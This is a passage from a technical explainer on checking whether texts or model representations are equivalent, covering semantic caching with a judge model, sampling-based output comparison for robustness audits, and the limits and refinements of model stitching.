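A developer can also combine distance with a judge. Xin and Abouelseoud let the cache accept very close matches, reject distant ones and send the rest to a second model that read the new question and the stored answer. With a perfect second model, the cache could reuse answers for 20 to 28 percentage points more of the requests at the same error rate. A small model without extra training gained 0.9 to 3.1 points on one benchmark and worsened results on the other. After they trained it on labelled examples from each benchmark, it beat the plain threshold at every setting they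 compared. But on several years of customer-support messages, the share of correct matches changed over time, and the extra training worsened results. A developer therefore has to repeat the validation when the inputs change.

### Comparing outputs

For an argument that needs the output test, the most direct check is to compare what the model does with each text. A full comparison is impossible because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, as Liu and colleagues explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10¹⁰² possible replies of 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore work from samples, but a harmful reply that occurs 1% of the time has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 samples.

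Two texts can also produce different outputs and still mean the same thing, as with the two descriptions of the disease programme, because a change of emphasis is enough to alter what a speaker is likely to say next.

### Model stitching

To compare two models, researchers sometimes use model stitching. They run an input through the early layers of one model, pass the resulting states through a small trained map, and feed the output into the later layers of the other. If the combined model still performs well, they conclude that the two models represent inputs similarly. This tests what the later layers can use, which distance doesn't measure.

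However, stitching can succeed between models that have almost nothing in common. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched models trained on entirely different tasks, and even clusters of random noise, into image classifiers. A likely reason is that the map only has to send each cluster to a place that the later layers assign to the right class. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the map to reproduce the second model's states instead of the right answers, as a compromise between comparing states and comparing performance.

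In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) found that this version can also give misleading results. They trained one classifier on pictures in which the colour of a single pixel indicated the class. It did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures, yet every standard form of stitching gave high scores for similarity between its deeper layers and those of an ordinary classifier.

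To fix this, they started from random noise and adjusted it until it gave the first model almost the same state as a real picture. They then trained the map on these artificial inputs, requiring the combined model to treat them as the second model does. If the first model had relied only on the pixel, an artificial input could give it almost the same state as a cat picture, while the second model would treat that input as noise. With this training, the measured similarity between the two classifiers fell to chance level.

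Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no independent measure of similarity, so they had to judge for themselves whether the results made sense. The same idea could be used to carry out the sixth step of the procedure for text. A developer could search for texts whose states lie within the threshold of a given prompt's state, and have people check whether those texts mean the same thing as the prompt.
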